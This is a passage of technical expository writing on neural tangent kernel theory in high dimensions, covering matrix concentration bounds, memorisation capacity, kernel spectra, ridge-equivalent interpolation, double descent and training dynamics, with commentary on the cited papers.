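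For the cubic activation h_3 with N = n, the eigenvalues of K_N spread from 0 to 4 although K tends to the identity, while F_N tends to 3I in operator norm. The tangent kernel T_N therefore has eigenvalues from 3 to 7, although its expected value tends to 4I. In general, T_N is as far from its expected value as K_N is from K, since the error of the first-layer part vanishes.

### The matrix Bernstein inequality

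The sign-cancellation argument is only a heuristic, because the errors in different entries are dependent. Proofs for finite width usually rely on the matrix Bernstein inequality, which treats each neuron's contribution as one random matrix. Let Z_1, …, Z_N be independent random symmetric n×n matrices with mean zero and operator norm at most R, and let v be the operator norm of Σ E[Z_i²]. Then for every t > 0,

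P(‖Σ Z_i‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2n exp(−t²/(2v + 2Rt/3)).

The same bound holds for scalars without the factor n. The factor appears for matrices because the sum could be large in any of n dimensions, but increasing t² by a factor of log n is enough to offset it.

For the first-layer part, neuron i contributes M_i/N, where M_i = D_i XXᵀD_i/d and D_i is the diagonal matrix of the values σ′(⟨w_i,x_j⟩). If B bounds the norm of every M_i, then M_i² is at most B M_i as a quadratic form, and averaging gives v ≤ B‖F‖/N. For ReLU the entries of D_i are 0 or 1, so we can take B to be the norm of XXᵀ/d, which is about 4 when n = d. Both B and ‖F‖ stay bounded in the proportional limit, so the inequality gives a deviation of order √(log n/N), which vanishes.

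In the second-layer part of the kernel matrix, neuron i contributes a rank-one matrix built from its outputs on all n inputs. Its norm is the sum of the squared outputs, which for ReLU is about n/2, or 500 when n = 1000. The bound on K_N − K is therefore small only if N is much larger than n, consistent with the rate √(n/N) that Wang and Zhu proved.

The guarantee is conservative even for F_N. For ReLU with n = d = 1000 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the inequality requires about 2100 neurons to keep the deviation below 0.25, the smallest eigenvalue of F. The estimates above suggest that 1000 neurons keep it below 0.1. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) combines the same inequality with a Taylor expansion to bound the operator norm for more general inputs, as a step towards describing early training.

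### Fitting arbitrary labels

Montanari and Zhong use matrix Bernstein to control the error relative to F itself. They take inputs uniform on the sphere of radius √d, weights uniform on the unit sphere, and any activation whose derivative grows at most polynomially, which includes ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. With high probability,

(1 − η)F ≤ F_N ≤ (1 + η)F, where η is of order √((n + d)/(Nd)), up to logarithmic factors.

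The inequalities compare quadratic forms, so they hold in every direction at once and bound every eigenvalue. If n is at least of order d, the error η is small once Nd exceeds n by a factor of a suitable power of log(Nd). When n and d grow in proportion, the width N therefore only has to grow like a power of log d.

The smallest eigenvalue of F_N follows from the linear form. For n between order d and d², apart from logarithmic factors at the upper end, it is at least the variance of σ′(G), up to a vanishing error. If n also exceeds d, it converges to that variance, which is 1/4 for ReLU. This is because the linear and rank-one terms together have rank at most d + 1, so with more than d + 1 samples, only the identity term contributes in some directions. For n beyond this range, more of the low-degree terms stop behaving like the identity, and the limit is the part of E[σ′(G)²] that comes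 from the remaining degrees.

A positive smallest eigenvalue means the n feature vectors are linearly independent. The linearised network can then fit any labels exactly, including pure noise, by solving n linear equations in Nd unknowns. No linear model can fit arbitrary labels with fewer parameters than samples, so Montanari and Zhong's condition is the best possible apart from the logarithmic factors, which may be an artefact of the proof. In their simulations with ReLU in 20 dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue became positive and the training error dropped to zero very close to Nd = n.

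A network with 2N neurons can also fit n arbitrary labels almost exactly under the same condition on Nd, because it can approximate the linearised model to any accuracy. As ε tends to zero, the difference σ(⟨w + εa,x⟩) − σ(⟨w − εa,x⟩), divided by 2ε, approaches ⟨a,x⟩σ′(⟨w,x⟩). This proves that suitable weights exist but does not show that gradient descent finds them.

A converse bound applies to any choice of network weights within limits on their size. Montanari and Zhong take Gaussian inputs with random labels of 1 or −1, and require the network to get noticeably more than half of the labels right with some margin. If the weights are at most polynomially large in d and the margin is at least an inverse polynomial, n can be at most of order Nd log d. Without these limits, a network with a specially built sawtooth activation could memorise far more labels, but the fit would be fragile.

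### Spectra at linear width

In *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, Fan and Wang (2020) derive the limiting eigenvalue distribution of the whole tangent kernel, including the noise in K_N, when every width grows in proportion to n. They assume Gaussian weights and an activation with two bounded derivatives, scaled so that σ(G) has mean zero and variance one. The derivative condition excludes ReLU. The inputs need not have independent coordinates, but they must be nearly orthogonal, with pairwise inner products that shrink faster than n^(−1/4) after the inputs are scaled to length about one.

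For a two-layer network, T_N has the same limiting eigenvalue distribution as

K_N + μ_1² XXᵀ/d + (E[σ′(G)²] − μ_1²) I.

The first-layer part thus appears in its linear form, while the second-layer part keeps its finite-width noise. The formula omits the rank-one term because a single eigenvalue doesn't affect the distribution. *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling* (Benigni and Paquette, 2025), whose theorem concerns n of order Nd, describes the first-layer part in the proportional limit as a multiple of the identity. That description leaves out μ_1² XXᵀ/d, which should stay in the formula because its eigenvalues reach 4μ_1² when n = d and the inputs have independent coordinates.

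The identity term keeps the spectrum away from zero even when there are fewer neurons than samples and K_N is singular. If n exceeds N + d + 1, there are directions in which K_N, the linear term and the rank-one term are all zero. For ReLU, the results for F_N then imply that the smallest eigenvalue of T_N is about 1/4.

Fan and Wang also treat networks with any fixed number L of hidden layers. Let K_ℓ be the conjugate kernel of hidden layer ℓ, with K_0 = XXᵀ/d. The tangent kernel has the same limiting spectrum as

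K_L + Σ_{ℓ=0}^{L−1} μ_1^{2(L−ℓ)} K_ℓ + rI, where r = Σ_{j=1}^{L} (E[σ′(G)²]^j − μ_1^{2j}).

Each K_ℓ comes from the one before it in two steps. The nonlinearity first turns an eigenvalue s into μ_1² s + 1 − μ_1², again the linear-plus-identity form. The finite number of neurons then spreads the eigenvalues out, just as estimating a covariance matrix from a limited sample does. If μ_1 = 0, only K_L and the identity remain in the tangent kernel, so its spectrum is a shifted Marchenko–Pastur law.

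Depth increases the explicit identity term. For tanh scaled to variance one, going from one hidden layer to five raises r from about 0.25 to 4.3 and lowers the coefficient of XXᵀ/d from 0.93 to 0.70.

In a simulation with 3000 Gaussian inputs in 1000 dimensions, five hidden layers of 6000 neurons and an arctangent activation, the eigenvalues closely followed the predicted densities. Fan and Wang repeated the test on 5000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, with five layers of 10,000 neurons. The predictions held after they removed the ten strongest principal components. Without that step, the conjugate kernel still matched its prediction but the tangent kernel did not. A few strong components give many pairs of images a large inner product, so the entrywise multiplication by XXᵀ/d no longer shrinks the off-diagonal entries.

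Their theorems describe the bulk of the spectrum and prove that the largest eigenvalue stays bounded. The theorems do not rule out isolated eigenvalues, so they do not show that T_N converges to any matrix in operator norm.

### How far worst-case bounds overstate the width

Proofs that gradient descent fits the training data usually need a lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue at initialisation and a bound on how much the kernel changes during training, which can require very large widths. According to Montanari and Zhong, the first such proof, by Du and co-authors in 2018, required the width N to exceed a constant times n⁶/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel. Later work reduced the requirement to Nd of order n². Montanari and Zhong's own comparison between a trained network and its linearisation, with output scale α = 1, still needs Nd to be much larger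 than both n² and n⁵/d⁴. They expect better proofs to relax this condition.

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a complete convergence proof for two-layer networks, with explicit constants and tanh as the worked example. The proof, which was checked by computer in the proof language Lean, shows that if the width is large enough, the training error decays exponentially with probability at least 1 − δ. Zhu evaluated the width conditions for δ = 0.01 on two small data sets with inputs drawn from a sphere.

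| Requirement on the network | 16 inputs in 8 dimensions | 32 inputs in 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| As many first-layer weights as inputs | 2 neurons | 2 neurons |
| Initial kernel within 0.3 of its average, sharper variance bound | 7,500 to 11,200 | 14,200 to 18,300 |
| Initial kernel within 0.3 of its average, standard variance bound | 400,000 | 1.7 million |
| Full convergence theorem | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

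The two middle rows apply the same matrix Bernstein inequality to the same networks and differ only in the value of v. The standard v is the square of the largest possible norm of one neuron's contribution, multiplied by the number of independent contributions, as if they all reached that norm along the same direction. The sharper v is the norm of Σ E[Z_i²], which Zhu estimated by simulation. It lowers the required width by a factor of 36 to 53 on the smaller data set and 94 to 121 on the larger one. The sharper inequality is classical and has a proof checked in Lean, but the ratios are numerical estimates.

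A deviation of 0.3 is also too large to ensure that the smallest eigenvalue stays positive. Zhu estimated this eigenvalue for the expected kernel at 0.048 to 0.066 on the smaller data set and 0.054 to 0.086 on the larger one. The linear form gives 0.125 for tanh with both layers trained, but the lower estimates are plausible for dimensions this low. Keeping the deviation below half the eigenvalue on the smaller data set takes 0.55 to 1.4 million neurons with the sharper bound and 33 to 61 million with the standard one.

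The proof needs most of the width in the last row to control the kernel's drift during training. It bounds how far each neuron moves, then assumes that all these movements change the kernel in the most harmful way. The resulting width requirement grows like n⁴/λ⁴, and with λ near 0.05 the factor 1/λ⁴ alone is about 160,000. These widths are sufficient, so they do not show that a narrower network would fail. The linearised first layer needs at least the two neurons in the first row to fit arbitrary labels, but convergence of gradient descent is a stronger requirement. The width that training needs lies somewhere between these two bounds, which are fifteen orders of magnitude apart. In Montanari and Zhong's simulations, the linearised model fits its data almost as soon as Nd passes n, which puts the threshold for the linearised part of the problem at the lower end of this range.

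## What the fitted model learns and how large its test error is

At infinite width, the expected kernel K determines the fit. Regression with a linear-plus-identity kernel amounts to ridge regression on the raw inputs, so the test error in this limit has an exact formula. In a finite network, the noise in K_N raises the error and makes it peak when there are as many neurons as samples.

### Interpolation as ridge regression

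Take the minimum-norm interpolant for K and write c = K⁻¹y. For inputs of length √d,

f̂(x) = Σ_i c_i H(⟨x,x_i⟩/d).

Split the kernel function into H(q) = μ_0² + μ_1² q + r(q), where r contains every term of degree two or more. The interpolant then splits into a constant, a linear function and a remainder:

f̂(x) = θ_0 + ⟨θ,x⟩ + Δ(x), with θ = μ_1² Xᵀc/d and Δ(x) = Σ_i c_i r(⟨x,x_i⟩/d).

Replacing K by its linear form gives, apart from the constant, θ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + dγI)⁻¹y with γ = μ_*²/μ_1². This is the ridge regression solution, which minimises

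(1/d)‖y − θ_0 1 − Xθ‖² + γ‖θ‖².

The penalty γ is the implicit ridge. Replacing K with K + ηI adds an explicit penalty, and the total penalty becomes (μ_*² + η)/μ_1².

The interpolant equals the ridge regression prediction plus Δ, which lets it fit the training labels exactly. At a training input x_j, the i = j term of Δ is c_j r(1) = μ_*² c_j, which is the gap between the ridge prediction and the label y_j. At a new input there is no such term, and the other terms are small and largely cancel. For ReLU with n = d = 1000, Δ is therefore typically about 4 per cent as large at a new input as at a training input, and this ratio shrinks like 1/√d.

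Bartlett and colleagues call Δ the spiky component. For ReLU the spikes are quite broad, since r(q) is still 22 per cent of its peak value at an angle of 60 degrees from the training input. They are harmless because a random new input in 1000 dimensions is almost always nearly at right angles to every training input, where r is less than a thousandth of its peak.

### The exact error at infinite width

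Theorem 4.13 of Bartlett and colleagues gives the test error of this interpolant. The inputs have covariance matrix S, and their coordinates are independent with light tails after rescaling to unit covariance. The eigenvalues of S and the average of their inverses stay bounded, and n/d stays between two positive constants. The kernel function H is smooth near zero, with H(0) and H′(0) positive. The target f can be almost any function with slightly more than four finite moments, and the labels are f(x_i) plus noise of variance τ².

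Let ⟨β,x⟩ be the linear part of the target, with β = S⁻¹E[x f(x)], and let F² be the variance of what remains after subtracting the best linear function and constant. The effective penalty λ_* is the unique positive solution of

n − dγ/λ_* = tr[S(S + λ_*I)⁻¹].

For general S, the implicit ridge is γ = (H(t) − H(0) − H′(0)t)/H′(0) with t = tr(S)/d. The survey prints the left-hand side of the equation as n − nγ/λ_*, which is correct only when n = d. The version used here agrees with the survey's ridge problem and with Mei and Montanari's formula for wide networks.

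With T = tr[S²(S + λ_*I)⁻²], the theorem gives

- squared bias for the linear part: B = λ_*² ⟨β,(S + λ_*I)⁻²Sβ⟩/(1 − T/n)
- noise multiplier: V = T/(n − T)
- test error: B + τ²V + F²(1 + V).

The test error is the mean squared difference between the fitted model's predictions and f, not the noisy labels. The formula for it is accurate to within a power of 1/n, with probability at least 1 − Cn^(−1/4) for some constant C.

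In the last term, F² is the nonlinear part of the target that the model does not fit, and F²V is the test error that part adds by acting as extra label noise.

The form of B and V is easier to understand when the inputs are isotropic (S = I). Each fitted coefficient then behaves like the true coefficient divided by 1 + λ_*, plus Gaussian noise. The noise variance is proportional to the sum of τ² and the test error, because the part of the target that the fit gets wrong disturbs the estimates just as label noise does. Solving for the test error gives the denominators 1 − T/n and n − T.

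**ReLU with n = d.** For the ReLU kernel, γ = (π − 2)/π ≈ 0.363. With isotropic inputs and n = d, the equation for the effective penalty reduces to λ_*² = γ(1 + λ_*), so λ_* ≈ 0.811. Each coefficient shrinks to about 55 per cent of its true value on average. The test error is

0.289‖β‖² + 0.438τ² + 1.438F².

For the noiseless target x_1 + (x_1² − 1)/2, whose linear part has variance 1 and quadratic part has variance 0.5, the interpolant has a test error of about 1.01. The best linear function would have a test error of 0.5, and always predicting zero would give 1.5.

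The next table compares the ReLU kernel with minimum-norm least squares on the raw inputs (the γ = 0 case). The linear target has unit variance and no noise.

| n/d | ReLU, linear target | ReLU, noise multiplier | Least squares, linear target | Least squares, noise multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.50 |
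| 10 | 0.0016 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |

The implicit ridge matters most near n = d, where XXᵀ/d has eigenvalues close to zero and least squares amplifies noise along the corresponding directions without limit. The ReLU kernel keeps the amplification at 0.44, but it fails to recover 29 per cent of a noiseless linear target that least squares recovers exactly.

A larger γ increases the bias and reduces the noise multiplier. For mean-zero targets and n = d, the erf kernel (γ ≈ 0.09) has a bias of 0.15 and a noise multiplier of 1.18. The expected tangent kernel of a ReLU network with both layers trained (γ ≈ 0.68) has a bias of 0.38 and a noise multiplier of 0.25.

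### Finite width and double descent

Mei and Montanari proved a similar formula for random features models with N proportional to d. The inputs and weight vectors are uniform on spheres, and ridge regression with a fixed positive penalty determines the output weights. The activation and its derivative grow at most exponentially, and μ_0, μ_1 and μ_* are all non-zero. The target is a linear function plus a nonlinear part drawn from a Gaussian distribution that treats all directions alike, such as a quadratic form with random coefficients. The test error converges to

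‖β‖²B + (τ² + F²)V + F²,

where B is now the error for a linear target of unit size. B and V depend on only four numbers: N/d, n/d, the ratio μ_1²/μ_*² and the penalty divided by μ_*².

For a general penalty, B and V require the numerical solution of two coupled equations. As the penalty tends to zero, Mei and Montanari write them as ratios of long polynomials, which simplify considerably. Let B_∞ and V_∞ be the infinite-width values, and let λ_* solve the isotropic equation n/d = γ/λ_* + 1/(1 + λ_*). With more neurons than samples,

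B = B_∞ + [n/(N − n)] · λ_*/(1 + λ_*) and V = V_∞ + n/(N − n).

With fewer neurons than samples,

B = [n/(n − N)] · ℓ/(1 + ℓ) and V = N/(n − N),

where ℓ solves the same equation with N/d in place of n/d. These expressions take d to infinity before the penalty goes to zero. Mei and Montanari conjecture that they also hold for the exact minimum-norm interpolant.

For ReLU and n = 3d, the formulas give the following errors.

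| N/n | Error for a noiseless linear target | Noise multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 9.0 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.43 |
| infinite | 0.028 | 0.32 |

As the network widens, the test error falls, rises to a peak where the width N equals the sample size n, and then falls again to a much lower level. This pattern is called double descent. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, the smallest width at which the network can fit every training label. At that width, the feature matrix is square and has singular values close to zero, so fitting the labels exactly requires very large output weights.

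The peak appears even without label noise. Linear regression on isotropic inputs would show no peak on noiseless data, because only the variance diverges at the threshold. In the random features model, the neurons' nonlinear parts prevent them from representing a linear function exactly. Even with unlimited data, the best combination of N neurons leaves a share ℓ/(1 + ℓ) of the function's variance unexplained, and this share acts as noise in the fit. It is about 14 per cent when N = n = 3d and 45 per cent when N = d, although a linear model with d coefficients would leave nothing unexplained.

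Beyond the threshold, both B and V fall steadily with N, so among overparameterised networks with no penalty, the widest has the lowest error. In Mei and Montanari's plots for positive penalties, the lowest error also occurs at very large N/d, whether the penalty is fixed or chosen to be the best for each width. With the best penalty, the peak disappears and the error keeps falling as the width grows.

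Mei and Montanari tested the theory in a simulation with d = 100, n = 300, ReLU and three targets. Each target had the linear part x_1, which has variance 1. One had label noise of variance 0.5, and the other two had no noise but added a quadratic term of variance 0.5, either (x_1² − 1)/2 or x_1x_2/√2. The formula gives the same error for all three if the error is measured against the labels, including their noise. The simulated errors, averaged over 20 runs, nearly matched each other and the theory, including the peak at N = n. The theorem assumes a random nonlinear part, but these quadratic terms are fixed, so the simulation suggests that the result applies more broadly.

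In another simulation of the same size, the training error with a small penalty fell steadily as N grew and was close to zero once N exceeded n. The squared length of the output weights, multiplied by N/d, rose until N = n and then fell. If we take this quantity as a measure of complexity, networks become simpler as they widen beyond N = n, which is consistent with the second descent of the test error.

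### When added regularisation hurts

Whether an explicit penalty helps depends on the signal-to-noise ratio ρ = ‖β‖²/(τ² + F²), in which the nonlinear part of the target counts as noise. For very wide networks, Mei and Montanari show that there is a critical value of ρ. Below it, some positive penalty gives the lowest error. Above it, any added penalty makes the error worse. (The two inequalities in their formal statement are printed the wrong way round, but their text and plots agree with the order given here.)

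Their expression for the critical value simplifies to 1/γ, whatever the number of samples per dimension. This is because the best total penalty for ridge regression on isotropic inputs is 1/ρ in the present scaling, so it is larger when the labels are noisier. The kernel already contributes γ to this total. If γ is smaller than 1/ρ, an explicit penalty can supply the rest. If γ is larger, the interpolant already shrinks too much, and an explicit penalty increases the test error.

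The critical ratio is about 2.75 for ReLU and about 10.6 for erf. In Mei and Montanari's plots for ReLU with n = 10d, the lowest error occurs at zero penalty when ρ = 5 and at a positive penalty when ρ = 0.1, as the formula predicts.

Bartlett and colleagues state, without restricting the width, that a critical ratio exists. This cannot be right at N = n, because the error there diverges as the penalty vanishes, so some penalty must help however little noise the labels contain.

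When ρ exceeds 1/γ, interpolation is optimal only among non-negative penalties. A smaller total penalty would lower the test error, but is not possible with this kernel. In the extreme case of a noiseless linear target with n = d, the ReLU kernel's lowest test error is 0.289, while least squares on the raw inputs has zero error.

### Whether nonlinear kernels are worth using

In *Just Interpolate*, Liang and Rakhlin (2018) argued that El Karoui's approximation explains why kernel methods can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. The curvature of H regularises the fit and keeps the variance under control. They were answering many readers who had concluded from the approximation that kernels do not help in high dimensions, since if the kernel learns only a linear function, one could fit that function directly.

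For centred data with n comparable to d, their variance bound is essentially

(8τ²‖S‖/d) Σ_j s_j/(γ + s_j)²,

where s_1, s_2, … are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d. A linear kernel has γ = 0, so each term becomes 1/s_j, and a few tiny eigenvalues can make the sum enormous. With a curved kernel, no term exceeds 1/(4γ). For isotropic inputs, the bound is eight times the exact variance, so it identifies the right mechanism but overstates the size.

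They bound the squared bias by the squared kernel norm of the target times

min over k of [(1/n) Σ_{j>k} λ_j(K) + 2M√(k/n)],

where λ_j(K) is the j-th largest eigenvalue of K and M is the largest value of the kernel at a single input. This is small only if a few directions account for most of the kernel matrix. The target must also have a finite norm in the kernel's function space, which Bartlett and colleagues' theorem does not require.

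Small variance and small bias require opposite properties of the data. For the exponential kernel exp(2⟨x,x′⟩/d), which Liang and Rakhlin use as an example, the curvature penalty γ is roughly (tr(S)/d)², so it is small when the average variance of a coordinate is small. They computed both bounds, up to constants, for three covariance matrices with d = 100 and n = 500.

| Decay of the covariance eigenvalues | γ | Variance bound | Bias bound |
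|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.005 | 14.3 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Slow | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.62 |

In simulations with Gaussian inputs and a nonlinear target, the test error was also lowest at an intermediate rate of decay.

The variance and bias bounds can both go to zero. If a small share ε of the covariance eigenvalues equal one and the rest equal zero, the variance bound is of order εd/n and the bias bound is of order ε, so with n > d both go to zero as ε does. When d is much larger than n, both also go to zero if the average coordinate variance is about (n/d)^(1/3). Liang and Rakhlin point out that for isotropic Gaussian inputs the variance itself is large, not just its bound. In the ReLU example with n = d, the variance is 0.44 times the noise variance, however large n and d become.

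They also report experiments on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a Gaussian kernel to tell apart each of the 45 pairs of digits, using about 10,000 images per pair. Fitting the labels exactly gave a lower test error than a ridge penalty of 0.1 or 1 for all 45 pairs. In a second experiment with a finer grid of penalties, exact fitting was best for all but one pair. The covariance and kernel matrices both had rapidly decaying eigenvalues, as the theory requires.

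The MNIST results show that exact fitting can be the best choice on real data, but they don't show that curvature is the reason. The labels contain little noise, so a penalty would help little. The images are also far from isotropic, so the kernel may be fitting nonlinear structure that the linear approximation misses. Liang and Rakhlin did not compare the kernel with ridge regression on the raw pixels, which would have tested the objection directly.

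For the squared loss in the proportional limit, the objection is correct about prediction. The infinitely wide model has the same error as ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of at least γ, so raw ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty always does at least as well. Liang and Rakhlin's reply explains why interpolation need not lead to a very large test error, but it shows that the kernel has an advantage only over linear regression with too small a penalty.

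### Learning a rule and memorising exceptions

The nonlinear part is more clearly useful when the fitted model must also reproduce its training labels. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies data in which most labels follow a rule, the sign of a linear function, and a fraction ε, called facts, are random. A good model applies the rule to new inputs and reproduces the facts it was trained on. The training data don't mark which labels are facts, so the learner can't distinguish them from noise.

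Farné and colleagues derive both error rates for infinitely wide random features models using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. The error rates depend on the kernel only through μ_1 and μ_*. The linear coefficient μ_1 controls how well the model learns the rule, while μ_* provides the spikes that store the facts. A linear model has no spikes, and with the squared loss it cannot fit all the labels once n exceeds d.

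Their equations give these error rates for the squared loss with 10 per cent facts and n ≈ 2.2d. The best penalty here is the one that minimises the error on the rule.

| Model | Rule error, best penalty | Facts missed, best penalty | Rule error, no penalty | Facts missed, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.8% | 24% | 22.9% | 20% |
| erf kernel | 20.8% | 17% | 22.1% | 0% |
| ReLU kernel | 20.8% | 1% | 21.2% | 0% |

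With its best penalty, each of the three models reaches the same total ridge of about 0.94, so all three learn the rule equally well. They differ in how much of that ridge comes from the explicit penalty η, which lowers every spike to a fraction μ_*²/(μ_*² + η) of the height needed to reach the label. At the best penalty, this fraction is 39 per cent for ReLU and 10 per cent for erf, so the erf kernel forgets many more facts. A kernel with γ ≈ 0.94 would need no explicit penalty and could learn the rule and memorize the facts as well as this method allows.

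The equality between models holds only for the squared loss. With the hinge loss, which penalises only labels the model gets wrong or predicts with too small a margin, the lowest rule error is 20.9 per cent for the linear model, 20.7 for erf and 20.3 for ReLU. The lowest error any method could achieve is 20.1 per cent. The nonlinear part therefore improves prediction slightly here, even though it still acts only as noise and regularisation.

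### Training on gradients as well as values

In some applications the training data include the gradient of the target as well as its value. When a network predicts the energy of a molecule, for example, the gradient gives the forces on the atoms. Fitting both the value and the gradient is called Sobolev training. In *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) worked out when the gradient data improve predictions in the proportional limit.

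Their target is single-index, φ(⟨u,x⟩) for a random direction u, so its gradient always points along u. The training loss adds the squared error in the gradient to the squared error in the value, but only after projecting the gradient onto k random directions, where k stays fixed as d grows. The calculation extends Gaussian equivalence to the derivative of each neuron:

σ′(⟨w,x⟩) ≈ μ_1 + √2 μ_2⟨w,x⟩ + independent noise.

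Like Farné and colleagues, they use the replica method. They give numerical evidence for the extended equivalence and check the resulting error formulas against simulations.

In Sobolev training, each sample supplies k + 1 numbers to fit instead of one, which suggests an interpolation threshold near N = (k + 1)n. Fisher and colleagues do find that the peak in test error moves to wider networks. Sobolev training therefore helps mainly when the network has too few neurons to fit all the data. In very wide networks, it never improves predictions of the target's values over ordinary training. In their example with ReLU, one gradient direction, noiseless data and n ≈ 2.3d, training on gradient data slightly improved the widest networks' predictions of the gradient but worsened their predictions of the values.

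The small benefit is less surprising given that projecting the gradients onto k fixed directions provides information about only k of the d coordinates of u, a vanishing share as d grows. The error also stays random in the limit because it depends on how well these directions happen to align with u. Full gradients would reveal u almost immediately in the noiseless case, so the result does not rule out larger gains from them.

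## How predictions evolve during gradient descent

The error formulas so far describe a model at the end of training. During training, gradient descent fits some patterns in the labels long before others. When the kernel is fixed, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix determine how fast gradient descent fits each pattern, so we can also use the linear-plus-identity form to estimate when each pattern is learned.

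### A rate for each eigenvector

Let u_t be the vector of predictions on the training inputs after t steps, starting from zero, and let η now denote the learning rate. For the loss (1/2n)‖y − u‖², one step with kernel matrix K gives

u_{t+1} = u_t + (η/n) K (y − u_t), and therefore y − u_t = (I − ηK/n)^t y.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − ηκ/n, so after t steps about exp(−ηκt/n) of it remains. The residual therefore shrinks by a factor of e over a training time ηt of n/κ. The iteration is stable only if η is below 2n/‖K‖, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, and the smallest determines how long a complete fit takes.

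For an infinitely wide random features model, K ≈ μ_0² 11ᵀ + μ_1² XXᵀ/d + μ_*² I. When the inputs are isotropic with length √d, K acts differently on three kinds of direction.

- The constant direction has an eigenvalue of about μ_0² n, so fitting the average label takes a time of about 1/μ_0², whatever n and d are.
- A linear direction with eigenvalue s in XXᵀ/d has eigenvalue μ_1² s + μ_*² in K. If n is much larger than d, every such s is close to n/d, and the time is about d/μ_1².
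- If n exceeds d + 1, there are also directions that no linear function or constant can fit. Their eigenvalue is μ_*², and the time is n/μ_*².

The table gives these times for ReLU with d = 1000.

| Direction | n = 1000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 | 6 |
| Linear | 900 to 11,000 | 2,300 to 7,900 |
| No linear part | none | 110,000 |

With n = d, the model learns the linear function and memorises the training labels at the same time. In a typical direction, with s = 1, the linear function supplies 73 per cent of the fitted value at the training inputs and the spikes supply 27 per cent, and both grow at the same rate. With n = 10d, the linear function supplies about 96 per cent in the linear directions. Most of the label noise lies in the other directions, which take nearly thirty times as long to fit. In general, they take 1 + n/(γd) times as long as the linear directions, where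 γ is the implicit ridge. When n is much larger than d, the model therefore learns the linear part long before it memorises much of the noise.

Linear learning takes a time of order d regardless of the number of samples, but more samples delay memorisation. With unlimited data, a fixed kernel would fit quadratic functions after a time of order d², because their eigenvalues are of order 1/d². With far fewer than d² samples, the model memorises the labels first, after a time of order n, leaving no residual to drive further learning. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (2021) makes this kind of comparison precise for infinitesimally small steps and the squared loss, and identifies three stages from how training behaves with limited and unlimited data.

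### The constant comes first

With ReLU, gradient descent learns the constant direction hundreds of times faster than any linear direction. A network should therefore begin by predicting the average label for every input. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, observed this phase in linear networks with bias terms and in convolutional networks trained on MNIST digits. The outputs first approached the average label, varying little with the input, and only later began to differ between inputs.

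A non-zero μ_0 is one source of the fast constant direction, and Rubruck and colleagues identify two others. Trainable biases add multiples of 11ᵀ to the tangent kernel, even if they start at zero. The data can also make the constant direction fast, because ordinary images are similar enough that the leading eigenvector of their Gram matrix is close to the vector of ones. Convolutional networks without biases still learned the constant first on MNIST. Placing each class of digit in its own region of a larger image removed the correlations between classes, and the constant phase disappeared.

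If half the labels are 1 and half are −1, their average is zero and the constant phase does not show in the outputs. The large eigenvalue still limits the learning rate to below about 2/μ_0², whereas the linear directions alone would allow a rate of order d.

### A linear model that matches the kernel at every step

The timetable applies to predictions on the training inputs. At a new input the spikes nearly vanish, so the prediction should stay close to a linear function throughout training. Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022) state this as a theorem for the proportional limit in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*. The theorem covers kernels that depend smoothly on the inner product and lengths of the two inputs, including the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth. It assumes that the inputs are linear transformations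 of vectors whose coordinates are independent and have finite moments up to an order slightly above five.

For the random features kernel, the matching linear model is

g(x) = (μ_1/√d)⟨w,x⟩ + √(μ_0² + μ_2²/d) b,

with w and b starting at zero. Gradient descent trains it on the sum of squared errors plus (μ_*² + λ)(‖w‖² + b²), where λ is the kernel model's own ridge penalty. With equal learning rates, the theorem says that the two models' predictions at a random new input agree in the limit after any number of steps.

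The penalty μ_*² provides the implicit ridge. Adding μ_*² I to the linear model's Gram matrix gives the linear form of K, so with this penalty the linear model's predictions after t steps involve the same matrix power (I − ηK/n)^t as the kernel model's.

Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues tested the result with Gaussian inputs in 1500 dimensions and noisy labels from a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. A network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons and the matching linear model had the same test error throughout 100 passes over the data. In a second test, with 20,000 neurons and varying sample sizes, the tangent kernel and the linear model matched almost perfectly. The trained network differed only slightly from both, which the researchers attribute to its finite width and to stopping training after 150 passes.

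The proof has two gaps. First, it drops every term that contains ψ_i = ‖x_i‖²/d − 1, although some of these terms do not vanish when inputs differ in length. With σ = h_2, Gaussian inputs and n = d, for example, K contains ψψᵀ/2, and the kernel interpolant recovers about half of a target proportional to ‖x‖² − d at new inputs. The linear model can predict only a constant, because μ_1 = 0. The theorem therefore needs inputs of equal length or an additional feature for the length. Second, the proof treats the length of the label vector as bounded, but it grows like √n. Closeness in operator norm is therefore not enough, and the proof must also use the cancellation among the spikes at a new input.

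### When a linear model is the best possible

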